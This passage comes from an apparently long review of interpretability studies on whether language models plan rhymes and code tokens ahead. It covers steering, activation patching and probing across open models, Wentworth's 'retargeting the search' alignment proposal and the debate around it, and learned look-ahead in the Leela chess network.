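For each token, they first searched for a set of features that preserved most of the model's prediction when all the others were set to zero. This left 20,000 to 30,000 combinations of feature, layer and position. They kept those that pointed towards a word appearing later in the output and grouped those that pointed to the same word from the same place. They then applied the subtraction test from their definition of planning to each group.

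No group passed the test at any point in the line. The researchers examined the circuit for "habit" by hand and found some features for sounds such as "et" and others for compulsion, as in "had to grab". Features for "habit" itself mattered only at the last step. This is close to what Lindsey and colleagues had expected to find in Haiku.

The criteria could miss a plan for a rhyme sound because they accept only features that point to a particular later token. The verdict is also based on a single couplet. *Planning or Improvisation?* (Jacopin, 2026) adds much more data on models of this size, using six public cross-layer transcoders to study Gemma 2 2B, Llama 3.2 1B and the two smallest Qwen-3 models.

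Jacopin gave the models the first three lines of a poem and steered at the line break while they wrote the fourth. In Gemma, the injected word "around" became the first word of the new line in 703 of 720 samples, and in none without steering. A typical result was "Around the beach he soon found out." The intervention was strong enough to change the text, but its effect didn't last until the rhyme.

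The injection slightly increased the number of lines that ended in the injected rhyme, from 21 to 38, but some of those lines only repeated "around" or continued from it to a related word. Among lines that didn't contain the injected word, the count fell from 17 to zero.

These experiments depend on choosing the right features. No tool for building attribution graphs worked with these transcoders on Jacopin's hardware, so he selected features by the words they promote. This method favours features that act immediately before a word and might miss the kind found in Haiku.

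He therefore also ran a test on Gemma without a transcoder. At the line break, he replaced the whole state at every layer with the state from a poem that differed only in the last word of its third line, which set a different rhyme. The new rhyme appeared in 11 of 1,260 lines, compared with 4 without the replacement, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The test could have detected a success rate as low as 1.4%.

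This is good evidence that Gemma doesn't use the line break to carry its rhyme in these poems. The model might still carry the rhyme elsewhere, because it could attend to the last word of the third line. In the circuits that Hanna and Ameisen traced in larger Qwen-3 models, the rhyme comes from that word. *Where's the Plan?* reaches the same result by patching Qwen-3 models of up to 32 billion parameters, which rely on the rhyme word throughout the line.

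The new results also correct a claim in *What Is the Minimum Architecture for Prolepsis?* (2026), where Jacopin reported that two small models showed the same pattern as Haiku, with steering effective at only one position. According to the later study, this position was the last token of the prompt, right before the rhyme word. Random features also tended to have their largest effect there, though it was far smaller, so the location mostly shows where steering most easily affects the output. That doesn't explain the Haiku result, where the effective position was six words before the rhyme.

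### Planning and improvising in code

Nainani and colleagues also applied their method to 60 short Python problems that the instruction-tuned Gemma-2-2B solves. They classified 13 as planning and 11 as improvisation, and gave the other 36 neither label. Many cases were ambiguous, often because the later token was already in the prompt or because steering turned the output into nonsense.

In one problem, the model has to write a program that sorts pairs, each containing a school subject and a mark, by mark. It writes `sorted(marks, key=lambda x: x[1])`, where the "1" selects the second item of each pair. Features associated with that "1" are already active when the model is about to write the comma after `marks`. Subtracting them makes the model close the bracket instead, and the program then sorts by the wrong item. The comma only makes sense if a sorting rule follows, so the model seems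 to be preparing for a later token.

A second example is less convincing. The model has to compute the $n$th tetrahedral number and uses the formula $n(n+1)(n+2)/6$. Subtracting features for the "2" makes it write an incorrect recursive program. Nainani and colleagues trace the earliest of these features to the word "find" in "Write a function to find the nth tetrahedral number". That feature passes the test, but it can't represent a plan for this formula because the model hasn't yet read "tetrahedral" at that point. Later features in the same group might represent such a plan.

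The base version of Gemma-2-2B solved all 11 improvisation problems but only 7 of the 13 planning problems. A gap this large would rarely arise by chance (p ≈ 0.02 by Fisher's exact test, calculated from the published counts), but the planning problems may be harder.

In some failures, the base model seemed to plan badly rather than not plan at all. On the tetrahedral problem, it had features for the correct "2" but also for a minus sign that led to a wrong formula. When the researchers suppressed the minus-sign features, the model wrote the correct formula. On another problem, it planned to use the function `max`, while the tuned model planned to sort the digits. Nainani and colleagues conclude that instruction tuning refines planning but doesn't create it.

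Hanna and Ameisen compared base and tuned Qwen-3 models and found that, from 1.7B parameters upwards, the base models were slightly better at writing "an", but only the tuned models learned to write "is" reliably. They attribute this difference to the training data, since the a/an prompts resemble ordinary text and the is/are prompts involve arithmetic, a focus of instruction tuning.

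## Steering and patching one position across many open models

Two research groups have tested many open models for planned rhymes without using transcoders. They changed the hidden state at a single token near the end of a couplet's first line and checked how the model ended the second line.

Maar and colleagues steered 23 models with 1 to 32 billion parameters, from the Gemma 2, Gemma 3, Qwen3 and Llama 3 families. They tested the base and instruction-tuned versions of every model except Qwen3 32B, which has no public base version. On Manifund, a platform for funding charitable projects, Jim Maar put the computing cost at 600 to 800 dollars. His co-author Neel Nanda commented there that the result wouldn't be groundbreaking, but it was good to use very simple techniques to confirm what others had found with very elaborate ones.

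### One vector at one token

The researchers chose ten rhyme families, such as the words that rhyme with "night", and had Claude 3.5 Sonnet write 105 first lines for each. They used 85 of these lines to build steering vectors and the other 20 to test them. To steer from family 1 to family 2, they computed

$$s_{1 \to 2} = 1.5\,(\bar{x}_2 - \bar{x}_1)$$

where $\bar{x}_1$ and $\bar{x}_2$ are the model's average hidden states, at one layer and one token, over the first lines in each family. They added this vector either at the last word of the first line or at the newline after it, and the model then wrote the second line as usual. A multiplier slightly above 1 worked more consistently, perhaps because it makes up for errors in the averages.

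Every model generated 1,000 steered lines for each of 20 pairs of families, 50 for each test line. The researchers report results for the layer and position where steering worked best, so the rates measure the effect of a well-chosen intervention rather than a typical one.

Steering at the last word changed the rhyme in every model. In most of them, steered lines ended in the target rhyme family about as often as unsteered lines rhymed with the first line. That is roughly the most one could expect, since a model that often fails to rhyme will also often miss a new rhyme. The base versions of Gemma 3 1B and Llama 3.2 3B fell well short of their unsteered rates, which were already the lowest of any model.

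Jacopin doubts that these rates are comparable across models. In his replication, the difference between the two averages had a length of 4.0 in Llama 3.2 1B and 116.1 in Gemma 2 2B, so the same multiplier may disturb some models far more than others. Steering cut the share of rhyming lines in Llama 3.2 3B from 60% to 30%, but raised it by 20 percentage points in Gemma 2 2B. His figures are hard to compare with the original ones because he steered at a fixed depth instead of choosing the best layer, and reports how often lines rhymed rather than how often they switched to the target family.

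Jacopin had earlier reported in *What Is the Minimum Architecture for Prolepsis?* that steering vectors moved Gemma 2 2B to a new rhyme less than 0.5% of the time. He concluded that only transcoder features could redirect a planned rhyme. Citing Maar and colleagues, he has since narrowed that claim to a comparison with the six other methods he had tried.

### Removing the first line

A new rhyme at the end of a line doesn't show that the words before it lead up to it. Maar and colleagues tested this separately:

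1. The model writes a second line, with or without steering.
2. The researchers delete the first line and the last word of the second.
3. The model supplies a new last word.
4. The researchers count how often that word belongs to the intended rhyme family.

For example, after a first line ending in "brick", a model wrote "And stood for years, enduring every trick". Once the first line and "trick" are removed, only the words "And stood for years, enduring every" can favour a particular ending. If the model chose those words to lead up to "trick", it should end the line with that rhyme more often than would be expected by chance.

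Some words come up often whatever the rhyme, so the researchers estimated chance from how often the new words belonged to the other rhyme families. Without steering, the new words belonged to the original family more often than chance in every model. After steering, they belonged to the target family about as often as they had to the original one. Steering therefore seems to change the middle of the line as well as its ending.

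The baseline doesn't account for the subject of the poem, though. A first line that ends in "night" is often about darkness, and a second line about darkness can easily end in "light" even if rhyme has no effect on the model's output. Steering gives better evidence because the first line keeps its original subject. But a vector averaged over lines ending in "night", "light" and "bright" probably carries some of these words' meaning as well as their sound. The researchers replaced sets of lines in which one final word was too common, which should reduce this problem but not remove it.

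The test also can't show how early the model starts preparing for a rhyme. Steering turned Gemma 2 9B's "Soaring above where true joy will sing" into "Soaring above bathed in a golden light", where "in a golden" already suggested "light". A model that chose its rhyme only a few words before the end could therefore pass the test.

In this couplet, however, the rhyme affected the line from the word after "above". Without steering, the model's score for the start of "where true joy will sing" was 14.5 higher than its score for the start of "bathed in golden light". Steering at the newline put "bathed" ahead by 3.39. The researchers then turned the steering off and gave just two attention heads the outputs they had produced under steering. "Bathed" was still ahead, by 2.06, so the two heads reproduced most of the shift:

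$$\frac{2.06 + 14.5}{3.39 + 14.5} \approx 93\%$$

In three other couplets, the same two heads reproduced 59% to 89% of the shift. Throughout the second line, they read from the newline and the last word of the first line, but they usually affect the next word only near the end of the second line. The researchers picked points where steering had a large effect, so these four cases show how the rhyme can influence an earlier word but don't measure how often this happens.

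### Articles and verbs before an answer

Maar and colleagues also tested planning in answers to questions, using 20 pairs of nouns in which one takes "an" and the other takes "a", such as "elephant" and "whale". They built steering vectors from 13 questions that strongly suggest each noun, then tested them on five more such questions and on seven neutral ones, such as "What large mammal is endangered?" They steered at or near the end of the question, before the model had written either the article or the noun.

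In all 23 models, steering shifted the choice of article towards the one that fits the target noun. For example, when the researchers steered an "elephant" question towards "whale", the model used "a" more often and "an" less often. On the strongly suggestive questions, the target noun appeared much less often than it did when a question asked for it, presumably because the rest of the question still pointed to the original answer. Steering worked better on the neutral questions.

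These results extend what Hanna and Ameisen found about "an accountant" to many more models, but at the same short distance.

A smaller experiment on Gemma 3 27B used questions similar to Hanna and Ameisen's is/are prompts, with twenty test questions, ten with the answer 1 and ten with the answer 3. When the researchers steered from 1 towards 3, the model wrote "are" in 52.8% of cases but never wrote "3". The steering vector evidently changed the verb but not the number, so this half of the experiment is no evidence that the model planned its answer.

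Steering from 3 towards 1 rarely made the model write "is", but when it did, the number usually changed too. The model wrote "is" in 9.4% of cases and "1" in 9.0%. On one prompt, it wrote "is" 93% of the time and "1" 58% of the time. To check whether the number was just following the verb, the researchers added "is" to the prompt without steering, and the model never wrote "1". In at least a few cases, then, steering seems to have changed a representation of the answer that also influenced the verb.

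### Probes at the line break

The couplet experiments do not settle which token carries the rhyme. In *Where's the Plan?*, a small workshop study from May 2026, Nicole Ma and Nick Rui compared the last word of the first line with the newline after it. They studied 14 Qwen3, Gemma 3 and Llama 3 models with 0.6 to 70 billion parameters.

The first experiment used linear probes to predict the last word of a couplet's second line from a single hidden state. Each model completed 1,200 couplets, 1,000 of which were used to train the probes. The last word came eight tokens after the newline on average, yet probes at the newline and at the last word of the first line predicted it far better than probes on the opening tokens of the second line, which are closer to it.

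On ordinary text from the Pile, by contrast, accuracy fell steadily the further ahead the probes predicted. At eight tokens ahead, they did no better than a baseline that used only word frequencies.

The newline's advantage over the first token of the second line grew with model size. In Gemma 3, the largest gap in accuracy at any layer rose from 0.11 in the 1B model to 0.38 in the 27B model. In Qwen3 and Llama 3, the gap was clear only in the largest models.

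The comparison shows that couplets differ from ordinary text, but the usual objections to probes still apply. The probe itself could learn that "light" is a likely rhyme for "night", and Ma and Rui acknowledge that the newline may hold information from the rhyme word that the model never uses there.

In Gemma 2 2B, Jacopin found that two poems differing only in their rhyme word had measurably different newline states, with cosine similarity as low as 0.925. But replacing one state with the other didn't change the rhyme.

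### Patching the last word and the newline

Ma and Rui used activation patching to find out which position the models use. They wrote five pairs of prompts that differ only in the last word of the first line. In one pair, a woman feels "a sudden sense of" either "fright" or "fear". Every prompt also includes the first few words of the second line ("and hoped that" in this pair), so the experiment measures changes in the rhyme but can't show how a new rhyme would affect the opening of the line.

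The researchers ran the "fright" prompt, replaced the state at one position with the state from the "fear" prompt, and counted how often the second line rhymed with "fear". They drew 20 samples per pair, or 100 per condition. The table gives the share of second lines that took the new rhyme when the researchers replaced the state at every layer.

| Model | Patch at last word | Patch at newline |
|---|---|---|
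| Qwen3-14B | 63% | 7% |
| Qwen3-32B | 76% | 1% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 90% | 0% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 85% | 67% |
| Llama-3 8B | 79% | 2% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 75% | 2% |

No model except Gemma-3-27B exceeded 7% at the newline, including the smaller ones that the table leaves out.

In Gemma-3-27B, which has 62 layers, patching the last word one layer at a time has a strong effect in the early layers. This effect drops sharply around layer 30, just as patching the newline begins to matter. Ma and Rui call this shift a handoff. The newline's effect peaks at layer 33, where the patch produced the new rhyme in 63% of lines (95% confidence interval 48% to 78%). In Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.1-70B, by contrast, patching works at the last word in every layer and almost never at the newline. These two models keep relying on the rhyme word itself, although probes can find the coming rhyme at the newline.

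As a control, the researchers replaced the last-word state in two of the models with zeros or with a state from an unrelated sentence. Neither replacement produced the new rhyme more than occasionally, so the effect depends on which word the patched state comes from.

The exact success rate is uncertain, however, because it comes from only five prompt pairs. At layer 33 of Gemma-3-27B, the rate ranged from 40% to 90% between pairs, and confidence intervals based on so few pairs tend to be too narrow. The contrast between the models is probably still real. Ma and Rui repeated the comparison with steering vectors, ten rhyme families and far more prompts. Steering at the newline succeeded 85% to 95% of the time in layers 30 to 40 of Gemma-3-27B, but it had no effect in the other two large models.

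Maar and colleagues also found a strong effect at the newline in Gemma 3 27B. The only other model where they found one was Gemma 2 9B, which Ma and Rui didn't test. So at least two open models have a causal effect at the newline, as Claude 3.5 Haiku does. Size alone doesn't explain which models have it, because Gemma 3 12B, Qwen3 32B and Llama 3.1 70B are all larger than Gemma 2 9B and don't.

### How the rhyme reaches the newline in Gemma-3-27B

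Ma and Rui traced the handoff to five attention heads in layers 28 and 30. They ranked heads by how strongly the newline attends to the last word of the first line, then patched the highest-ranked heads together at the newline. Patching up to three heads had almost no effect, but patching all five produced the new rhyme in 46% of lines.

A stricter version isolates the route from the rhyme word through these heads:

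1. Run the original prompt with only the last-word state replaced, and record what the five heads then write at the newline.
2. Run the original prompt unchanged, except that the five heads write those recorded outputs at the newline.

This produced the new rhyme in 57% of lines, about 90% of the effect of replacing the whole newline state at the best layer. The 90% figure is very uncertain because there were few prompt pairs. Patching random heads had no effect, and neither did patching MLP outputs at the newline.

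The second line depends on more than the newline. Gemma 3 27B rhymed poorly when Maar and colleagues blocked attention to both the last word and the newline, but blocking attention to either one alone did much less harm. They suggest that some information about the rhyme bypasses the newline, which would explain why steering there is a little less effective than at the last word.

They also found evidence that Gemma 2 9B's hidden state at the newline contains more than the latest sound. They used a sparse autoencoder, a network similar to a transcoder, to break the model's hidden states into features. One feature is active on words that rhyme with "night" and on the newline after a first line with that rhyme. In a sample of 100 couplets, it was consistently inactive on the newline after the second line, which also ends in "-ight". Its activity therefore depends on whether another rhyme is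 due. A similar feature in Llama 3.1 8B isn't noticeably active on the newline, which fits with steering failing at that position.

### Why the three studies reach different verdicts

Maar and colleagues describe implicit planning as universal from 1 billion parameters upwards. Hanna and Ameisen find little backward planning in couplets up to 14 billion. Ma and Rui find only one model with a causally active newline. All three groups tested Qwen3-14B, and their results on that model don't conflict:

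| Study | What the researchers changed | Effect on the rhyme |
|---|---|---|
| Maar and colleagues | The average difference between rhyme families, at one token | Target rhyme about as often as the model normally rhymes |
| Hanna and Ameisen | Rhyme-sound features at the end of the first line | New rhyme in about 40% of lines |
| Ma and Rui | The whole state at the last word | New rhyme in 63% of lines |
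| Ma and Rui | The whole state at the newline | New rhyme in 7% of lines |

The studies agree that the state at the end of the first line affects the rhyme and that this model does not store the rhyme information at the newline, but they differ on whether this counts as planning.

Maar and colleagues, like Hanna and Ameisen, count a rhyme sound at the last word of the first line as forward planning if changing it changes the rhyme. But Hanna and Ameisen call it latent planning only if there is backward planning as well.

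Ma and Rui's definition of a causally active planning site requires only a successful patch. Taken literally, it would make the last word such a site in nearly every model they tested. But they describe these models as conditioning on the rhyme word, and they apply the label only to the newline in Gemma-3-27B. Their conclusion therefore depends on a distinction between reading a rhyme and planning one, which the definition doesn't include.

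The tests of backward planning also differ in how easy they are to pass. Hanna and Ameisen removed the last word of the second line and had the model replace it, but they kept the first line, so the model could take the rhyme from there whatever the middle of the second line suggested. Maar and colleagues deleted the first line, which makes even a slight bias in the remaining words detectable.

They also used different standards of success. Maar and colleagues tested whether the intended rhyme appeared more often than chance, whereas Hanna and Ameisen tested whether a steered line led to the new rhyme better than the original line did. The words of a line could favour "-ight" enough to beat chance, but too weakly to matter when the first line calls for "-ing". Both results could then be correct. Running both tests on the same lines from Qwen3-14B would show whether they are.

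### A changed rhyme word or a changed plan

The main problem in interpreting these experiments also applies to Hanna and Ameisen's couplets. Even a model that improvises has to use the last word of the first line to choose a rhyme. If steering makes the model treat "wing" as a word that ends in "-ight", the second line should rhyme with the new sound whether or not the model had already planned a rhyme.

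Some of the results look like a change of input. Steering at the last word typically works in the lower layers, where the state is still close to the word itself. In one of Ma and Rui's examples, they patched "night" over "dark" at the lowest layer, which is almost the same as editing the prompt, and the line then ended in "a strange and eerie light". Patching in "fear" led to "appear", and "pain" led to "rain". In all five examples they print, the model rhymed with the inserted word rather than repeating it, which is what one would expect if the patch changed the word the model had to rhyme with.

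Maar and colleagues considered a narrower version of this problem, in which steering only replaces a token shared by all the words in a rhyme family. They point out that most of the rhyming words are single tokens, and that those with several tokens often end in different ones. This makes a simple token swap unlikely, but the vector could still change the sound of the word the model has just read.

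The changes in the middle of the line are harder to explain this way. If a new rhyme makes Gemma 2 9B write "bathed" instead of "where", information about the rhyme is shaping the line before its last word. The model may be planning "light" by then, or it may have learned that words like "bathed" are common in lines with that rhyme. Either way, the result doesn't show that the plan existed at the position the researchers steered. The model could have formed a plan several words into the second line, using the altered rhyme information from that position.

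The newline is a better place to look for a plan because it has no rhyme of its own, but it could simply pass on the sound of the previous word. The five heads in Gemma-3-27B attend strongly to that word, and their outputs account for most of the newline's effect, so they may be copying its sound without selecting a word to rhyme with it. The evidence for a plan is stronger in Claude 3.5 Haiku, where injecting "green" at the newline made the model end the line with "green". If the injection had only changed which word the model rhymed with, an ending such as "seen" would have been more likely.

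Changing the planned word while keeping the rhyme the same can separate the two explanations. Maar and colleagues tried this at the newline, using a first line that ends in "tight". Both "night" and "light" rhyme with it, so a change in the perceived rhyme can't explain a switch between them. Steering changed the probability of a particular ending by at most 20 percent in Gemma 2 9B and 50 percent in Gemma 3 27B. This is the most direct evidence in either study that the newline can influence the choice of a particular word. However, the researchers tested only one first line and built the steering vectors from a handful of lines that each strongly suggested one of the two words. The vectors may therefore have changed the subject of the poem instead of a planned word.

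A patching experiment could control for this. Researchers would collect first lines that all end in "tight", some that reliably lead a model to "night" and others to "light", and copy only the newline state from a run with one ending into a run with the other. If the newline state carries just the rhyme, the ending shouldn't change. If it carries a planned word, the model should switch to that word and change the words before it to fit. To rule out an effect of subject matter, they could also copy newline states from lines on a different subject that lead to the same word as the original. Those copies shouldn't change the ending.

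The same experiment would work at the last word of the first line, where Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.1-70B store information about the rhyme. Since every first line would end in "tight", replacing the state there would no longer change the word to be rhymed. If the ending still switched from "night" to "light", these models would also be planning a word, one token earlier than Gemma-3-27B.

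## Whether replacing a planned word retargets a search

When researchers replaced the planned word "rabbit" with "green" in Claude 3.5 Haiku, the model wrote a different line that led to the new ending. This looks a lot like "retargeting the search", which alignment researcher John Wentworth proposed in 2022. Whether the edit is a small case of it depends on what counts as a search and on questions the couplet experiments didn't test.

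### Wentworth's proposal

Many schemes for aligning AI systems are complicated, and work better the more researchers can read from a model's internals. Wentworth argues that with good enough interpretability tools, researchers could skip the schemes and edit the system's goal directly. He makes two assumptions:

- Different minds that learn about the same world end up with roughly the same concepts (the "natural abstraction hypothesis"). An AI would then have an internal concept for something people want it to aim at, such as what its user intends.
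- The AI contains a general-purpose search process that can work towards many different goals.

If both hold, researchers would find the concept and the search process, then rewire the process or set its input so that the search targets the concept.

Alignment researchers often distinguish choosing the right objective (outer alignment) from making a system pursue it (inner alignment). Wentworth claims that retargeting eliminates the inner problem but leaves the outer one unsolved. He wouldn't trust the method with a superintelligence, because a slightly wrong target could be catastrophic. He also expects researchers would have to repeat the edit throughout training, including when the search process is only partly formed.

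johnswentworth (2022) wrote *What's General-Purpose Search, And Why Might We Expect To See It* as a follow-up because the word "search" had confused many readers. Some had pictured "babble and prune", generating complete plans and throwing out the bad ones, and had objected that this is too inefficient for training to favour. The post defines general-purpose search as a process that takes in a goal from a fairly broad range and returns a plan that achieves it. The definition doesn't specify how the process works inside.

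Wentworth thinks people rarely plan that way. Someone who needs groceries might first look for a free slot in their calendar, because time is their tightest constraint, and then pick a shop near wherever they will be, without ever listing whole trips. Similarly, a program looking for a route from Los Angeles to Seattle finds routes to places in between, such as Sacramento, and builds on those rather than listing complete routes.

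Each of these smaller problems is also a search problem, so the same process can solve it if it receives a different goal. Wentworth therefore expects training to favour retargetable search, since one reusable process takes fewer parameters than many specialised ones. Ivan Vendrov replied that the argument from recursion applies to recurrent networks, which feed their results back into themselves, but not to transformers. A language model falls between the two, because any search at the line break has to fit into a fixed number of layers, but the model runs again for every token of the next line and can read its earlier results.

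Oliver Sourbut objected that Wentworth's definition covers too much. He wouldn't call inverting a matrix a search, for example, even though it solves a whole class of curve-fitting problems. He reserves the word for processes that weigh proposals before adopting one. *Searching for Search* argues that "we don't even know what 'search' is". The couplet edit fits Wentworth's definition much better than Sourbut's.

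### Shah's objection and Wentworth's reply

Rohin Shah, another alignment researcher, calls retargeting an interesting baseline but doubts that the systems people care about will contain such a search. In a discussion with Wentworth, he described two designs the proposal might refer to.

In one design, the search is a subroutine. Other parts of the system choose subgoals, turn each into a search problem for the subroutine, and carry out the result. Retargeting the subroutine might then achieve little, because the parts that set the problems make the important decisions. In the other design, the whole system is a single search with one permanent goal. Shah sees no reason for that search to stay general, since training would improve it by adding shortcuts that only work for that goal.

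The standard route-finding algorithm, A*, shows why shortcuts matter. It explores the point $n$ with the lowest value of

$$f(n) = g(n) + h(n)$$

where $g(n)$ is the distance travelled so far and $h(n)$ is an estimate of the distance left. If $h$ is the straight-line distance to the destination, it adjusts automatically when someone enters a new destination. But if $h$ is a table of estimates learned for one destination, the program will search for the new one with the wrong guidance.

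Mark Xu made a similar point about Stockfish, a chess engine that combines search with specialised rules for judging who is winning. If someone retargeted it to have as many pawns as possible, most of those rules would be useless. Wentworth answers that good heuristics depend mainly on the environment and much less on the goal. General methods can also produce them. For example, ignoring the walls of a maze gives a straight-line estimate of the distance between any two points.

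Wentworth said he imagined the subroutine as close to Shah's first design, except that the search forms many of the subgoals by calling itself on smaller problems. Researchers would change only the outermost call and let the search generate its own subproblems. Shah accepted that a trained system could be structured this way and saw no strong reason why retargeting would fail on it. He still expected search to play a smaller role in real systems, with most of their skill specific to the domains they were trained on.

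The remaining disagreement is largely about what trained networks contain. The editing experiments provide some of the few relevant data, although a planned rhyme would correspond to one of the inner calls, not the outermost one.

### Five requirements

Neither Wentworth nor Shah gives a checklist for deciding whether an edit has retargeted something. The proposal and the objections to it suggest five requirements:

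1. **Researchers can locate the representation of the target.** Otherwise there is nothing to replace.
2. **A separate process reads that representation.** Raising the score of "green" just before the last word also produces "green", but it sets the output directly and gives no process a new target.
3. **The same process serves many targets.** A network could instead have learned a separate routine for each target, and the edit would then only switch between routines.
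4. **The means adapt to the new target.** The steps before the target have to change so that they lead to it.
5. **The quality of the output survives.** In Xu's example, Stockfish would pursue its new goal but play badly.

None of these requires the process to generate alternatives and weigh them, so a process could meet all five and still not be a search in Sourbut's sense.

The table applies the requirements to four edits from the experiments on language models.

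| Requirement | "Rabbit" to "green", Haiku | "Texas" to "California", Haiku | Agreement features, Qwen-3 | Last-word steering, 23 open models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target located | Yes, though only about half the poems had planned-word features | Yes, but it is a middle step | Yes, in the larger models | Unclear: may be the sound of the word just read |
| Separate process reads it | Probably | Yes | Partly | Partly: traced to two attention heads in one model |
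| Many targets | Two injected words, 25 poems | Yes | Many nouns, but few forms to choose from | Ten rhyme families |
| Means adapt | Yes, but not measured | No steps to adapt | One word | Yes by one test, no by a stricter one on another model |
| Quality survives | Mostly | Yes | Largely untested | Rhyming does, in most models |

Changing "Texas" to "California" has the best evidence for a separate process, because different features handle the state and the request for its capital. Still, it would be odd to call this retargeting, because the network behaves here like a function that takes a state and returns its capital, and the edit changes its input. Sourbut's matrix inversion is a bit like this, since it also gives the right answer for many inputs. An edit can therefore meet every requirement but the fourth without involving any planning, so the fourth should count most.

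**Agreement features.** Adjusting a single article or verb is the smallest kind of adaptation, usually a choice between two forms. In the main experiments, the researchers strengthened or suppressed a noun that the prompt already called for rather than replacing it, so the results don't show that the model would change the article to match a new noun. The small Chinese experiment did swap nouns, with mixed success.

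The last-word steering experiments cover far more models and targets than the others, but they may only have changed the model's representation of the rhyme word it had just read, which is much like editing the prompt. Language models already take on new tasks when the prompt changes, so this kind of retargeting is not a new finding. Wentworth's proposal is to change what a system aims at while its instructions stay the same.

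Replacing "rabbit" with "green" is the only edit that at least partly meets all five requirements. The evidence is most limited for the third, because the published success rate covers only two injected words.

### The case for calling the Haiku edit retargeting

The strongest evidence is that the model rebuilt the whole line around "green", although the researchers changed neither the prompt nor the weights. The new line led sensibly to an ending that the model would almost certainly not have chosen otherwise. It meets Wentworth's definition of a search, which requires the plan to achieve the goal the search was given.

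Wentworth's proposal doesn't require a dedicated representation of a goal. It would connect the search to a concept that the system already uses for other purposes, and the special part would be the place where the search reads its target. So the common objection that the "green" feature isn't dedicated to a goal, because it is also active when the model merely reads the word "green", seems weaker than it looks. In the carrot couplet, steering affected the rhyme only at the newline, so the newline may be a place where the search reads its target.

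### The case against

No published study has shown Haiku generating several candidate lines, comparing them and keeping the best one. The attribution graph contains two candidate endings, "rabbit" and "habit", but that doesn't show that the model worked out a line leading to each.

The candidate endings may compete by activation strength. Suppose, with invented numbers, that "rabbit" has an activation of 5 and "habit" of 3, and that the strongest candidate becomes the last word of the line. Suppressing "rabbit" would then produce "habit", and injecting "green" at 10 would produce "green", as in the experiments. This could happen without any computation that evaluates whether a good line can end in each word.

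Learned associations could also explain the adapted words, since the lines Haiku writes after an injection tend to use common lead-ins, such as "like a" before an animal. If each word has its own associations, the network contains many small routines rather than one process that serves many targets.

Researchers could test this by injecting a much wider range of words, including some that rarely end a line of verse, such as "although" or "seventeen". A general process should still find a reasonable route to many of them. Associations learned from poems should give poor results for words that poems seldom end on, and the gap between common and rare endings would indicate how much of the work they do. (The rare words would need features that are just as clear, or a failure might only reflect a weak injection.)

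For now, "retargeting" seems a fair description of what the researchers did to this line, but the evidence doesn't support calling the process they retargeted a "search" unless one accepts Wentworth's broad definition.

### Look-ahead in a chess network

Chess is a useful comparison because researchers know the right future moves. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) studied the network that proposes moves in Leela Chess Zero, the strongest chess engine based on a neural network. The researchers removed the separate search program that the full engine uses to explore possible games, so any look-ahead had to happen inside the network in a single pass.

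This network is a 15-layer transformer with 109 million parameters. It treats each of the 64 squares like a token, and information can pass between any two squares. It scores a move using only the final states of the square the piece leaves and the square it lands on. The researchers guessed that the network might also store information about future moves at the squares involved in those moves.

"Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network" starts with 900,000 puzzles that have one winning move and keeps about 22,500 that the chess network Leela solves but a weaker version of Leela doesn't. In one, White puts a knight on g6, Black's pawn has to take it, and White's rook then gives checkmate on h4, which is the third move counting both players' turns.

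The main experiment was activation patching. The researchers made a small change to the board that altered Leela's choice but had little effect on the weaker network, and copied the state of one square from the altered position into the run on the original. They measured the effect in log odds, $\log\frac{p}{1-p}$, where $p$ is the probability of the correct first move. In layer 10, replacing the state of the square where the third move lands lowered the log odds by 1.88 on average. If the probability had been 50%, it would fall to

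$$\frac{1}{1 + e^{1.88}} \approx 13\%$$

By comparison, even the most influential of the other squares in each puzzle lowered the log odds by only 0.55 on average. This comparison excludes the altered square and the square where the first move lands.

They also found an attention head in layer 12 that often carries information from the third move's landing square to the first move's. Blocking that connection lowered the log odds by more than 1.5 in over 10% of puzzles, a much larger effect than blocking the head's other 4,095 connections together. Other heads follow the moves of a particular piece. In puzzles that continue past the third move, they stopped the heads for the relevant piece from carrying information away from the third move's landing square. This lowered the log odds by at least 1.5 in 60% of these puzzles, which suggests that the network uses these heads to compute the consequences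 of the third move.

A probe could also read the third move's landing square with 92% accuracy, compared with 15% on a randomly initialised network. Its design copies the way an attention head matches two positions:

$$\Pr(t_3 = y \mid t_1) = \text{softmax}_y\big(h_y^\top U^\top V\, h_{t_1} + c\big)$$

Here $t_1$ and $t_3$ are the landing squares of the first and third moves, $h_y$ is the state of square $y$, and $U$, $V$ and $c$ are learned.

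This evidence resembles the evidence for Haiku's rhyme, in that the network represents a later step and uses it to choose an earlier one. But Jenner and colleagues use "search" only for comparing several lines of play, and say they didn't test for that.

### Two lines of play

Cruz (2025) tested for this in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*. He extended the analysis to the fifth and seventh moves, where the effects are weaker. He then collected 609 puzzles in which Leela gives each of two first moves, which begin different lines of play, a probability of about one half. When he disrupted the landing square of the third move in one line, the network often became more likely to choose the first move of the other.

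The closest result in Haiku is that suppressing "rabbit" leads to "habit". In the chess experiment, however, Cruz changed information about what one of two competing moves would lead to, without interfering with the moves themselves, and the balance between them shifted. That is decent evidence that the network considers consequences when it chooses, though Cruz cautions that he can't tell true planning from sophisticated pattern matching.

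The comparison may still be very simple. In *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer*, Lin, Jin and colleagues (2026) traced circuits through a newer version of Leela, using transcoders for the MLP layers and a similar sparse replacement for attention. They found that the pathways for different candidate moves run largely in parallel, and that the important information gathers on the squares each move uses. In one position, the network assigned a probability of 28.8% to an immediate checkmate and 35.8% to a weaker check. Lin and colleagues attribute the mistake to the network overweighting defensive considerations around a pawn.

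If the pathways are mostly separate, the candidates may interact only at the end, when the network turns their scores into probabilities. That would be competition by strength, which is also the deflationary explanation of "rabbit" and "habit". So competition by strength doesn't rule out search, even in Sourbut's sense. To tell whether there is search, we need to know whether a candidate's strength depends on where it leads. In Leela it does, at least in these puzzles, but nobody has shown that the strength of "rabbit" at the newline depends on whether a sensible line can end in it.

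Researchers could test whether the model evaluates its candidate endings by using first lines that share a rhyme but differ in how hard they make it to write a sensible second line ending on one of the candidates. If the model does evaluate them, that candidate should already be weaker at the newline after the first lines that make it harder to use, before the second line begins. The first lines would have to be equally close in topic to the candidate, because a change of subject could also weaken it.

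### When the network finds the right move and plays another

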